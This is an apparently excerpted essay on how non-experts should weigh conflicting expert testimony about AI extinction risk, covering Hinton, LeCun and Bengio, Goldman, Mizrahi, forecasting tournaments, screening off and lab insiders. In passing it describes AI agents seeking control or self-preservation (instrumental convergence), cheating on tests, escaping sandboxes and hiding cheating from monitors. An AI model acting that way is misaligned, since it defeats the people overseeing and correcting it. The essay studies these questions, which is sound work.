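The arguments are difficult to use because a novice often can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. He may still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert has an answer to every piece of evidence her rival offers, and the rival never answers hers, that suggests she knows more, even though the novice can't check the answers. Goldman calls this indirect justification. The novice infers greater expertise from the performance, and then infers from the expertise that her conclusion is more likely to be right. Either inference can fail. Speed and fluency are even weaker signs of expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have them without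 knowing more.

Hinton and LeCun don't show such a pattern, since LeCun has an answer to Hinton's argument about subgoals and Hinton has a reply. Most people encounter the two men in short press quotations, which leave out most of what either would say in response to the other.

Agreement among other experts strengthens a claim only if they think for themselves, since a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, however many there are. Credentials show that established experts think someone has mastered the methods and basic facts of a field, so they are little help in choosing between two winners of the same award. An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of cancer-drug research, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

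Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice who could already judge an expert's past answers would hardly need the expert, but some answers become easy to check with time. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, though anybody there on the day will be able to see for themselves. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that novices don't.

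A forecast of extinction is harder to check than the forecast of the eclipse. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to confirm Hinton's warning. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will be only weak evidence for an estimate of zero over an estimate of 10%. Survival would have had a 100% chance under the first and a 90% chance under the second, so the likelihood ratio in favour of zero would be about 1.1.

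Their nearer predictions are more useful because novices will be able to check them, at least roughly. Hinton predicts a large incident by the end of 2027, and LeCun predicts the rise of world models. Either man could be right about his nearer prediction and wrong about extinction.

### Mizrahi's objection

All of this assumes that an expert's opinion is worth something. Mizrahi (2013) denies this in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*. He argues that an expert's opinion strongly supports a claim only if it makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that research on experts shows it doesn't. He has in mind cases where the truth is unknown and the only reason to believe the claim is that an expert says so.

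Mizrahi's best-known evidence is Philip Tetlock's long study of forecasts by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, which were only slightly more accurate than chance. Mizrahi argues that nobody would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time, so nobody should trust experts who do about as well. He would often prefer a fixed decision procedure. Emergency staff at Cook County Hospital, for example, diagnosed patients with chest pain more accurately when they followed such a procedure than when they used their own judgement.

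In a later paper, *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi adds that training doesn't remove ordinary biases. He cites experiments in which doctors' decisions, like those of patients, depended on whether the experimenters described a treatment as a potential gain or a potential loss. Professional philosophers' moral judgements changed with the order in which they read the cases, just as other people's did.

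Walton replies that Mizrahi has reduced the argument to a single premise, "an expert says so", and left out the questions that would expose a bad appeal to authority. Mizrahi answers that however many premises or questions Walton adds, he still assumes that expert judgement is evidence, and this assumption needs defending. Mizrahi is right that the questions can't make an unreliable expert reliable, but they might separate better opinions from worse ones. A poor average for experts as a whole doesn't show how accurate the opinions that pass the questions are, and measuring that would need a separate study.

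Seidel's *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water* (2014) challenges the evidence instead. Tetlock studied predictions, which are inherently risky, but experts also report established facts. A history professor is much more reliable on what happened than on what will happen next. Most of Mizrahi's studies also come from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many influences interact, so their findings may not apply to physics or even to football, where Seidel would rather ask the coach of China's national team who will win a Chinese league match than flip a coin.

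Seidel also suggests that people who do no better than chance aren't really experts, but he admits that this could protect expertise from any evidence against it. Mizrahi presses this objection in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*. He adds that not all the studies he cites were about predictions. In one, clinical neuropsychologists failed to detect adolescents who were faking brain damage. He also points out, with some justice, that Seidel supports his claim about economics by quoting an eminent economist, Amartya Sen.

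A later paper in the exchange, *Mizrahi and Seidel*, supports Mizrahi's claim that expert predictions are unreliable and Seidel's claim that this doesn't discredit expert opinion in general. The distinction between predictions and other expert opinions is sensible, although the neuropsychologists suggest that it isn't quite so neat.

Extinction falls on the wrong side of that line, because Hinton's warning and LeCun's reassurance are both predictions about systems that don't exist yet. The claim that experts can't predict the future is as good a reason to ignore LeCun as to ignore Hinton, though people who make it usually use it against Hinton. Mizrahi's decision procedures don't help either, because there are no past extinctions by AI to test one on, whereas the hospital had plenty of past patients.

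Even so, weak evidence has some value. Suppose an expert gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 55% of the time, whichever answer is right. The likelihood ratio for his "yes" is 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.2. A reader who thought "yes" was 10% likely to be right should move to about 12% after hearing "yes" and to about 8% after hearing "no".

### The critical questions as a Bayesian network

Walton's own method is weakest at handling degrees of support. He concedes that Carneades doesn't yet have a way to show how much one expert's opinion strengthens or weakens another argument. Some argumentation theorists have therefore rebuilt his questions as a Bayesian network, a diagram of statements joined by arrows. Each statement has a table of probabilities that depend on the statements pointing to it. "The expert asserts A" has arrows coming from A and from whatever makes the expert reliable.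 Someone who hears the assertion can then work backwards to the probability of A.

The theorists also revised the questions to fit research on when experts do well. Under the revised field question, the expert must work in the right field and be good at the particular task, and the subject must be regular enough that people can learn to predict it. Events can be predictable even when they are far off, as astronomers can say decades ahead when Halley's Comet will return.

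A small network with invented numbers shows the effect. A reader gives a forecast a 10% probability, and then an expert endorses it. The expert is reliable only if he is competent at this kind of forecasting and the subject is predictable, and these two conditions are independent. A reliable expert endorses 80% of true forecasts and 20% of false ones, while an unreliable one endorses half of each.

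| Chance that the expert is competent | Chance that the subject is predictable | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2.9 | 24% |
| 90% | 20% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 100% | 20% | 1.3 | 12% |

When the subject is probably unpredictable, becoming certain that the expert is competent raises the reader's probability by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Another prize for Hinton or LeCun would therefore hardly matter to a reader who thinks that nobody can forecast the effects of superintelligent machines. Reassurance also has little effect. If the expert in the second row rejected the forecast, the reader's probability would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

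A checklist wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't show how much a good answer to one question is worth when the answer to another is bad. The network's drawback is that somebody has to fill in the tables. When modellers know nothing about a factor, they often give every possibility the same probability, and the result can then depend on how they happened to divide up the possibilities. For extinction, the important entry is how predictable the subject is, and two careful readers could put very different numbers there. They would then be right to give the same quotation from Hinton, or from LeCun, different weights.

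## Whether skill in building AI is expertise about its dangers

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are experts on how neural networks learn. Walton's field question asks whether that makes them experts on extinction too.

Goldman calls expertise objective when a person really has it and reputational when many people believe they have it. The laureates have both kinds of expertise about how neural networks learn. They also have a reputation for expertise about extinction risk from AI, since journalists keep asking them about it, but that reputation may come only from their other work.

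Goldman divides the questions in a field into primary ones, which researchers want to answer, and secondary ones, about what evidence exists and what leading researchers make of it. Expertise in his weaker sense is knowledge of the secondary questions, and a reader can check for it. Nobody can look up the answer to a primary question such as whether AI will kill everyone. But why some researchers expect capable agents to seek control is a secondary question, so a reader can find out whether a famous researcher knows the argument and states it fairly.

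### What someone would need to know

The extinction question draws on at least five kinds of knowledge, and different people have them:

- Machine learning. This covers how systems learn and what better ones will be able to do, so it bears most on whether systems smarter than people are coming soon.
- The alignment literature. Its authors study whether training gives systems goals that nobody intended, and how anyone could tell.
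- Security. People who break into computer networks for a living know how sandboxes fail. Specialists on viruses or nuclear weapons know how many people an attack could actually kill.
- Institutions. Safeguards only work if companies pay for them and governments react in time. People who study regulation, accidents and wars know most about that.
- Forecasting. Somebody has to turn all this into a probability, and some people do that measurably better than others.

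The laureates won their award for machine learning, but they also have some other relevant knowledge. Bengio has moved his research to AI safety, and Hinton and LeCun saw large AI companies from the inside at Google and Meta. None of them specializes in pandemics or nuclear weapons, the subjects that matter most for the claim that nobody would survive. This weakens Hinton's list of ways AI could kill everyone as much as it would weaken any assurance LeCun might give that none of those ways could work.

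### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured how well AI experts know the alignment literature. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but he also contacted about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers.

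Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements. The most important term for extinction is "instrumental convergence", the tendency, central to Hinton's argument, of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining control or staying switched on. Some 63% of respondents, and 70% of the academics, had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

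Their opinions formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the second tended to expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control on their own, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Hinton would fit well in the second cluster. LeCun fits less neatly in the first, since he wants to build machines that pursue objectives.

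Many people don't belong fully to either cluster. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the alignment terms. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off the AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. Other links were weaker. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

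Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the pattern would look the same if concern came first, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who think the worry is silly. His experiment does little to support his explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts, including an essay on alignment by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but it was the only part of the study that could have shown knowledge changing anyone's mind.

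The sample of safety researchers is also small. They made up nine per cent of the 111 respondents, or about ten people, and there may have been fewer. Every average that Field reports for their opinions is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Most came from the ERA:AI fellowship, so they may have had the same teachers and reading lists. The fellowship also paid for the survey. Field admits that people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond.

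Researchers may also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, although most of them didn't know the term "instrumental convergence". 43% were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", although many of them probably do it every week, since it is the textbook name for fitting a model by minimising its errors on the training data.

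The survey is decent evidence that many good machine-learning researchers haven't read much about alignment, but it does little to show that reading about it would alarm them. Ignorance can't explain the split among the laureates, since LeCun argued about exactly this idea with Russell on Facebook in 2019.

### Regularity and feedback

If all three laureates know the arguments, their long experience might still give them a sound intuition about the answer. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, worked out when such intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

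In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues and enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Nurses in newborn intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. A stock trader has no such cues, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feeling certain doesn't make up for the lack of either condition, because people feel certain when their information is consistent, and weak evidence can seem very consistent when it repeats itself.

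Training neural networks meets both conditions. A researcher changes something, runs the experiment and sees the result, often within hours, and does this thousands of times in a career. Forecasting human extinction meets neither condition, because extinction has never happened and nobody has learned what comes before it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as having slow feedback on accuracy and few good stand-ins for the long-run outcome.

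Researchers can check some smaller claims within weeks, such as whether an agent cheats on a test or gets out of a sandbox. Kahneman and Klein call expertise in only some of a professional's tasks "fractionated" and think it is the norm. Auditors, for instance, are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting fraud. The laureates' intuitions should therefore be most useful for predicting what the next AI systems will be able to do, and much less useful for predicting how governments will react.

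Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions about which patients would get typhoid came true because he felt their tongues with unwashed hands and infected them. A developer who penalises an AI for cheating and then sees less of it could be misled in a similar way, if Bengio is right that the cheating may just be harder to see. Conversely, a warning of disaster that leads companies to build good safeguards will look like a false alarm.

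The two conditions apply to intuition, and careful reasoning can sometimes work without them. Engineers landed people on the Moon without having practised there because they had well-tested theories of motion and rockets. Nobody has a comparable theory of whether or how AI would cause extinction.

### Fame and accuracy

Tetlock's 2005 study, which Mizrahi cites against experts in general, covered 284 experts and more than 80,000 forecasts. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts' long-term forecasts of political events were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock thought this was because journalists like people with one big idea and a bold story, whom he called hedgehogs. Foxes, who draw on many ideas and qualify their predictions, forecast better but are less interesting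 to interview.

This applies to LeCun as much as to Hinton, since both are quotable and reporters quote them constantly. But it may not apply strongly to either, because they became famous for research rather than commentary and, as Big Think points out, it isn't clear that Tetlock's findings about politics carry over to AI.

One might expect fame among scientists to be a better guide than fame among journalists. Huang, in *Track Records*, tested a version of this with a computer simulation. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin, makes some errors in interpreting the result, and then combines that evidence with the opinions of the colleagues who have predicted best so far:

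new belief = c × own evidence + (1 − c) × average belief of the chosen colleagues

The weight c differs from one scientist to another, and everyone can see everyone's full record. Huang compared this with a version in which the scientists rank each other but ignore each other's opinions. The scientists who listened to each other were less accurate overall and worse at recognising the real experts among them, because everyone settled too early on the views of a few people. Real science is much richer than coin tossing, but deferring to prestige failed here under conditions that should have been ideal for it, and nobody has a full record of predictions for Hinton or LeCun.

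### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared knowledge of a subject with skill at forecasting. It brought together 89 specialists on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and similar threats with 80 superforecasters. The first two rows below come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the last from Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. "Catastrophe" here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

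| Median forecast, by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

Neither group changed its views much during four months of discussion, even with prize money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they would not be embarrassed if a forecast for 2100 proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

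The specialists' higher estimates may not reflect superior knowledge. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so a general sense that the world is dangerous may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the specialists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. According to a reader who commented on the announcement, 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

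Another reader pointed out that in a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, which seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter. Newsnight offered Hinton a percentage, and he might have reacted differently if it had given the same risk as "1 in 10" or asked an open question.

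By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows are for tests of language models in competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

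| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column is the specialists' probability divided by the superforecasters', which measures how strongly each outcome favours the specialists' picture of AI progress. The four outcomes aren't independent, because they all reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent, but a combined ratio nearer to 4 than to 65 seems more reasonable.

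Over the full set of questions, however, the specialists were only about as accurate as the superforecasters. On climate technology they did worse. They expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. So specialists may just expect technology to advance quickly, which would make them look insightful only when it does. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple forecast of no change.

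The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk, so a reader can't settle the matter by following the participants who scored best. Formal methods for weighting experts by past accuracy can't settle it either, because they only work where someone can check the outcomes (Herrmann 2022, *Prediction with expert advice*).

### The laureates' own predictions

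Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all made predictions with dates or clear conditions, and some of these are now checkable.

Hinton's best-known failed prediction was about radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in 2016 he said "People should stop training radiologists now", adding that it was completely obvious deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, AI reads some kinds of scan about as well as radiologists do, but hospitals still want more radiologists, and American programmes offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images and had got the timing wrong. His prediction was more accurate about what neural networks could learn than about how hospitals would use them.

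He did better with a forecast he gave the Guardian in 2015, that computers would have common sense within a decade. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were having ordinary conversations with chatbots. "Common sense" is vague enough that critics can dispute whether the forecast came true, but most AI researchers in 2015 would have thought it bold.

LeCun's wrong predictions are mostly about language models. In a podcast with Lex Fridman in January 2022, he gave the example of someone pushing a table with an object on it. The object moves with the table, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Little more than a year later, GPT-4 was answering such questions correctly. LeCun can fairly say that a right answer doesn't prove understanding, but his claim was about what these models would never learn.

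In 2023 he gave a more general argument that language models are doomed. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets 0.1% of tokens wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. LeCun said that this could not be fixed without a major redesign. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if every error ruins the answer and the model never notices one. Later models learned to check their reasoning and backtrack, and by July 2025 AI systems could write proofs at the level of an Olympiad gold medal. LeCun's defenders could say that the extra training amounts to the redesign he said was needed, although the models still produce one token at a time.

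LeCun's most impressive prediction came in 2016, when he argued that machines would get most of their knowledge by predicting parts of their input, and comparatively little from labelled examples or rewards. He was largely right, since language models, which he distrusts, learn mainly by predicting text.

Some of their predictions can't be judged yet. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use the current kind of language model as the central part of an AI system, which can be checked between 2028 and 2030. Bengio's record is the hardest to judge because his range is so wide. In 2023 he expected AI to match people within roughly five to twenty years, so his prediction may remain unsettled into the 2040s.

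Hinton and LeCun have each made mistakes that fit their views on extinction. Hinton expected AI to transform a profession much sooner than it did, and LeCun expected too little of language models. A reader who corrected for this would put the risk somewhat lower than Hinton does and somewhat higher than LeCun does. The correction should be small, since it rests on a few predictions that people remember mainly because they make good stories.

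### Kelvin and Rutherford

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was one of the founders of the science of heat. In 1862 he used it to calculate the age of the Earth. He assumed that the planet began as molten rock at a temperature T and had been cooling by conduction ever since. The longer it had cooled, the more slowly the temperature would rise as one went down a mine. If G is that rate of increase and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock, then

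age = T² / (π κ G²)

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, but Kelvin calculated an age of about 98 million. He allowed for anything between 20 million and 400 million, and by 1897 he had narrowed this to between 20 and 40 million. Many geologists thought that rocks and fossils needed far longer to form, but they couldn't fault his mathematics.

Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because of an assumption about the planet's interior, not because of his mathematics. In 1895 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, pointed out that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily deep inside it than near the surface. Geophysicists have since shown that allowing for radioactivity, discovered in 1896, would barely have changed Kelvin's answer, although people often blame his error on not knowing about it.

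Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods of the day, which used much more energy than they released. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the Times and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day or so. The first reactor ran in Chicago nine years later. *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Russell's essay in Field's experiment, takes its title from Rutherford's remark.

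People who warn about AI often quote Rutherford, because he dismissed the prospect of atomic power, which was later achieved. Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is a better warning for anyone who puts a number on the risk. He gave a range that looked cautious, but it only allowed for uncertainty in his measurements, and his main error came from something else. Hinton's 10% and Huang's 0% could both be wrong in this way. We can't tell from these two cases how often great scientists are wrong about questions close to their field, because people rarely retell the cases where they were right.

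### The case for listening to the builders

The best reply to all this is that nobody knows these systems better than the people who build them. Perry and Szilard saw what Kelvin and Rutherford had missed because they knew the physics, not just because they had good general judgement. In the Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters gave the AI advances that later happened less than half the probability that the specialists did. A security expert or a political scientist who wants to know what AI will be able to do in five years has to ask somebody who builds it.

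AI researchers' technical knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but it is no reason to prefer either Hinton or LeCun, and little reason to prefer famous researchers to others. Hinton left Google in 2023, and LeCun's company is working on a different kind of system. The engineers who train and test the newest language models know them in more detail than any laureate does, and even those engineers often can't explain why a network behaves as it does.

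The reply is also weaker for the later steps of the argument that AI could cause extinction. Despite their mistakes, the people who build AI are the best source on whether much more capable systems are coming soon. But an epidemiologist who has never trained a neural network may well know more than all three laureates about whether an engineered virus could kill everyone.

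## What an expert's name adds when the reasons are public

Hinton and LeCun have both publicly explained why they hold their views. Once a reader understands Hinton's argument that capable agents will seek control, it isn't obvious why his Nobel Prize should make it more convincing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone, argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that a reader who fully knows the arguments has very little left to learn from the standing of the person who made them.

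He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else should trust the geologist far more. If both then present full, equally good technical cases and the references check out, the geologist has a minor advantage at best. But a listener who starts with only the credentials still has a lot to learn from the arguments.

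The difference comes from what causes what. When a claim is true there is usually evidence for it, and experts believe the claim because they have seen the evidence. Their belief is a sign that the evidence exists, and a reader who has examined the evidence no longer needs the sign. Probability theorists call this screening off. With the vertical bar meaning "given", it looks like this:

P(claim | reasons, name) = P(claim | reasons)

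Yudkowsky gives the example of a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and usually makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate. Mizrahi's advice to go straight to the evidence instead of relying on an expert rests on much the same idea.

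### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that a new monitor reliably catches AI agents that cheat, and a reader gives this a 20% chance of being true. A published test of the monitor comes out well 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. An expert reads the test and has no other evidence. She endorses the claim 90% of the time after a good result and 10% of the time after a bad one. (All of these numbers are invented.)

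Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a test of it gives a good result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. An expert who sees the result endorses the claim 90% of the time after a good result and 10% of the time after a bad one. She therefore endorses it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if it is true and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if it is false. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, so a reader who hears nothing else should move from 20% to 42%. A reader who sees the good result himself should move to 50%, because the result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If he then hears that the expert agrees, he should stay at 50%, because her endorsement now has a likelihood ratio of 1. After a good result, she endorses the claim 90% of the time whether or not it is true.

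| What the reader has to go on | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The expert's endorsement | 42% |
| The good test result | 50% |
| The good result and her endorsement | 50% |
| A test he only half understands, which looks good to him | 29% |
| The half-understood test and her endorsement | 46% |
| The good result, and her endorsement of a second, unpublished test | 74% |

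More eminence wouldn't change the fourth row. If an expert never misread a test, a reader who heard only her opinion could reach 50%, the same figure he would reach by reading the result himself.

Her opinion does add something in the last three rows. The reader who half understands the test judges it correctly only 70% of the time, so her endorsement is worth 17 percentage points to him. In the last row she has seen a second, independent test that is as good as the first, so her endorsement gives the reader evidence he can't get elsewhere.

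### Readers who cannot check the reasoning

Few readers can judge the test. Yudkowsky concedes that a technical argument is just "impressive noises" to someone who can't follow it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, observed that a layman usually hasn't done the research behind a claim and couldn't do it. He often can't judge the quality of the research either, and he may not even understand how it supports the claim. Hardwig, a philosopher who struggled with first-year calculus, believed in relativity despite being in this position himself.

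He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layman can raise an objection, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. Asking other experts about the first expert helps, though it means relying on even more experts.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was calculated. When the laureates discuss the Hugging Face attack, they likewise have to rely largely on OpenAI and METR for what the agents did.

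A lay reader can check some of the argument about extinction. Readers don't need expertise to see that more control would help a system with many tasks, or that nobody has tested LeCun's proposed architecture at anything near human level. The names of Hinton and LeCun should count for little on these points. Most readers do need experts on the harder question of whether today's training methods tend to produce systems that seek control.

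The experts are divided, and Hardwig thinks that when they are, the layman should suspend belief or admit that he is choosing on some non-rational basis. Goldman objects that this makes trust sound blind, since a layman can still find out things about the speakers, as the juror in his example does with the eyewitnesses.

Readers can also easily overestimate their ability to check an argument. In 2024 a reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that popular cranks often win debates against experts in front of audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may miss it. In 2007 Yudkowsky told readers not to apply his rule to global warming, because there are so many relevant observations that readers judging them on their own would do even worse than by choosing an authority. The argument about extinction is shorter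 but draws on several fields, so a reader may be able to check one step and not the next.

### Judgement that nobody can write down

Some of what experts know never gets into their arguments. Yudkowsky accepts that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of practice. He also thinks that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, which a reader can't discover by studying only the evidence they present. For both reasons he would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself.

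Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the laureates' experience deserves weight on how to train a neural network. They may well have a sense of what will work that they couldn't fully explain. An unexplained hunch about extinction has no such support, whether it comes from Hinton, who is worried, or LeCun, who is not.

Hinton's 10% estimate has no calculation behind it for readers to assess, so they can rely only on his authority. Screening off, in which an expert's name adds no evidence once the reasons are known, therefore doesn't apply.

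A government has an additional reason to ask for arguments. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in 2026, that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. This requirement for legitimate policy applies equally to officials who rely on LeCun's reassurance, but a private person could still reasonably be moved by an expert's hunch.

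### What laboratory staff can see

According to 董's summary of a CNBC report, Bengio said on 9 September 2026, just after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, that scientists at the leading laboratories often notice risks months before a model's public release. He repeated in an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), that laboratory staff have far more information than the public. If he is right, their testimony can inform even a reader who has studied everything in print.

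Goldman describes a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody tells him about the passing traffic. He may reasonably believe the description until he opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The laureates can see much less of unreleased models than the staff of the companies developing them can. Hinton retired from Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Bengio was the only one of the three who had never taken a job with a technology giant, as TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions* reported that year. LeCun presumably has unpublished results about his own company's world models, but they reveal little about what OpenAI or Anthropic is testing. Any of the three may hear things privately from people inside those companies, but a reader can't know whether they do.

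Coxon was well placed to observe AI development because he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Leaving then makes it more likely that he meant what he said, but not that he was right.

Coxon's best-known claims, however, are about the people building AI. He said that they sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express fears in private which they tone down for the press. Other insiders have largely confirmed that such worries are common. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that one Anthropic employee told colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI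 companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the warning.

This is good evidence about what laboratory staff believe, but weaker evidence about AI, because they might believe it for reasons that are already public. Hubinger's explanation of his own estimate relies partly on such reasons. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he wrote that the risk from present models is low, referring readers to Anthropic's published risk report, and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. A reader can assess that reasoning without trusting him. Outsiders can't fully check how fast AI is speeding up research inside the company, so his word should carry extra weight on that question.

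Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees are more concerned, according to International Business Times. Perhaps senior people have seen alarming results that junior people haven't. But the same pattern would appear if the people who joined early and have since risen were already more worried about AI than later hires.

Insiders' private knowledge also has limits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every leading laboratory has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that developers are "sort of growing" these systems instead of designing their behaviour. Developers learn a lot by giving a model tasks and watching what it does, so they may know months before outsiders that it can break into a network. That doesn't mean they know what goals a much more capable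 successor would have.

A lead of some months helps in predicting the next model but much less in predicting the next decade. It also lets outsiders check some insider testimony by testing a model after its release and comparing the results with the warnings. Outsiders can't do this with models that a company keeps for its own use, and unfortunately those may matter most for Hubinger's worry about self-improvement.

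A researcher at an AI lab who says an unreleased model is harmless also has private evidence, and deserves the same hearing as Coxon. The public will rarely hear from her, because researchers who find nothing alarming rarely resign to say so. Testimony in the newspapers is therefore not a fair sample of what insiders think, although companies also have reasons to keep bad results quiet.

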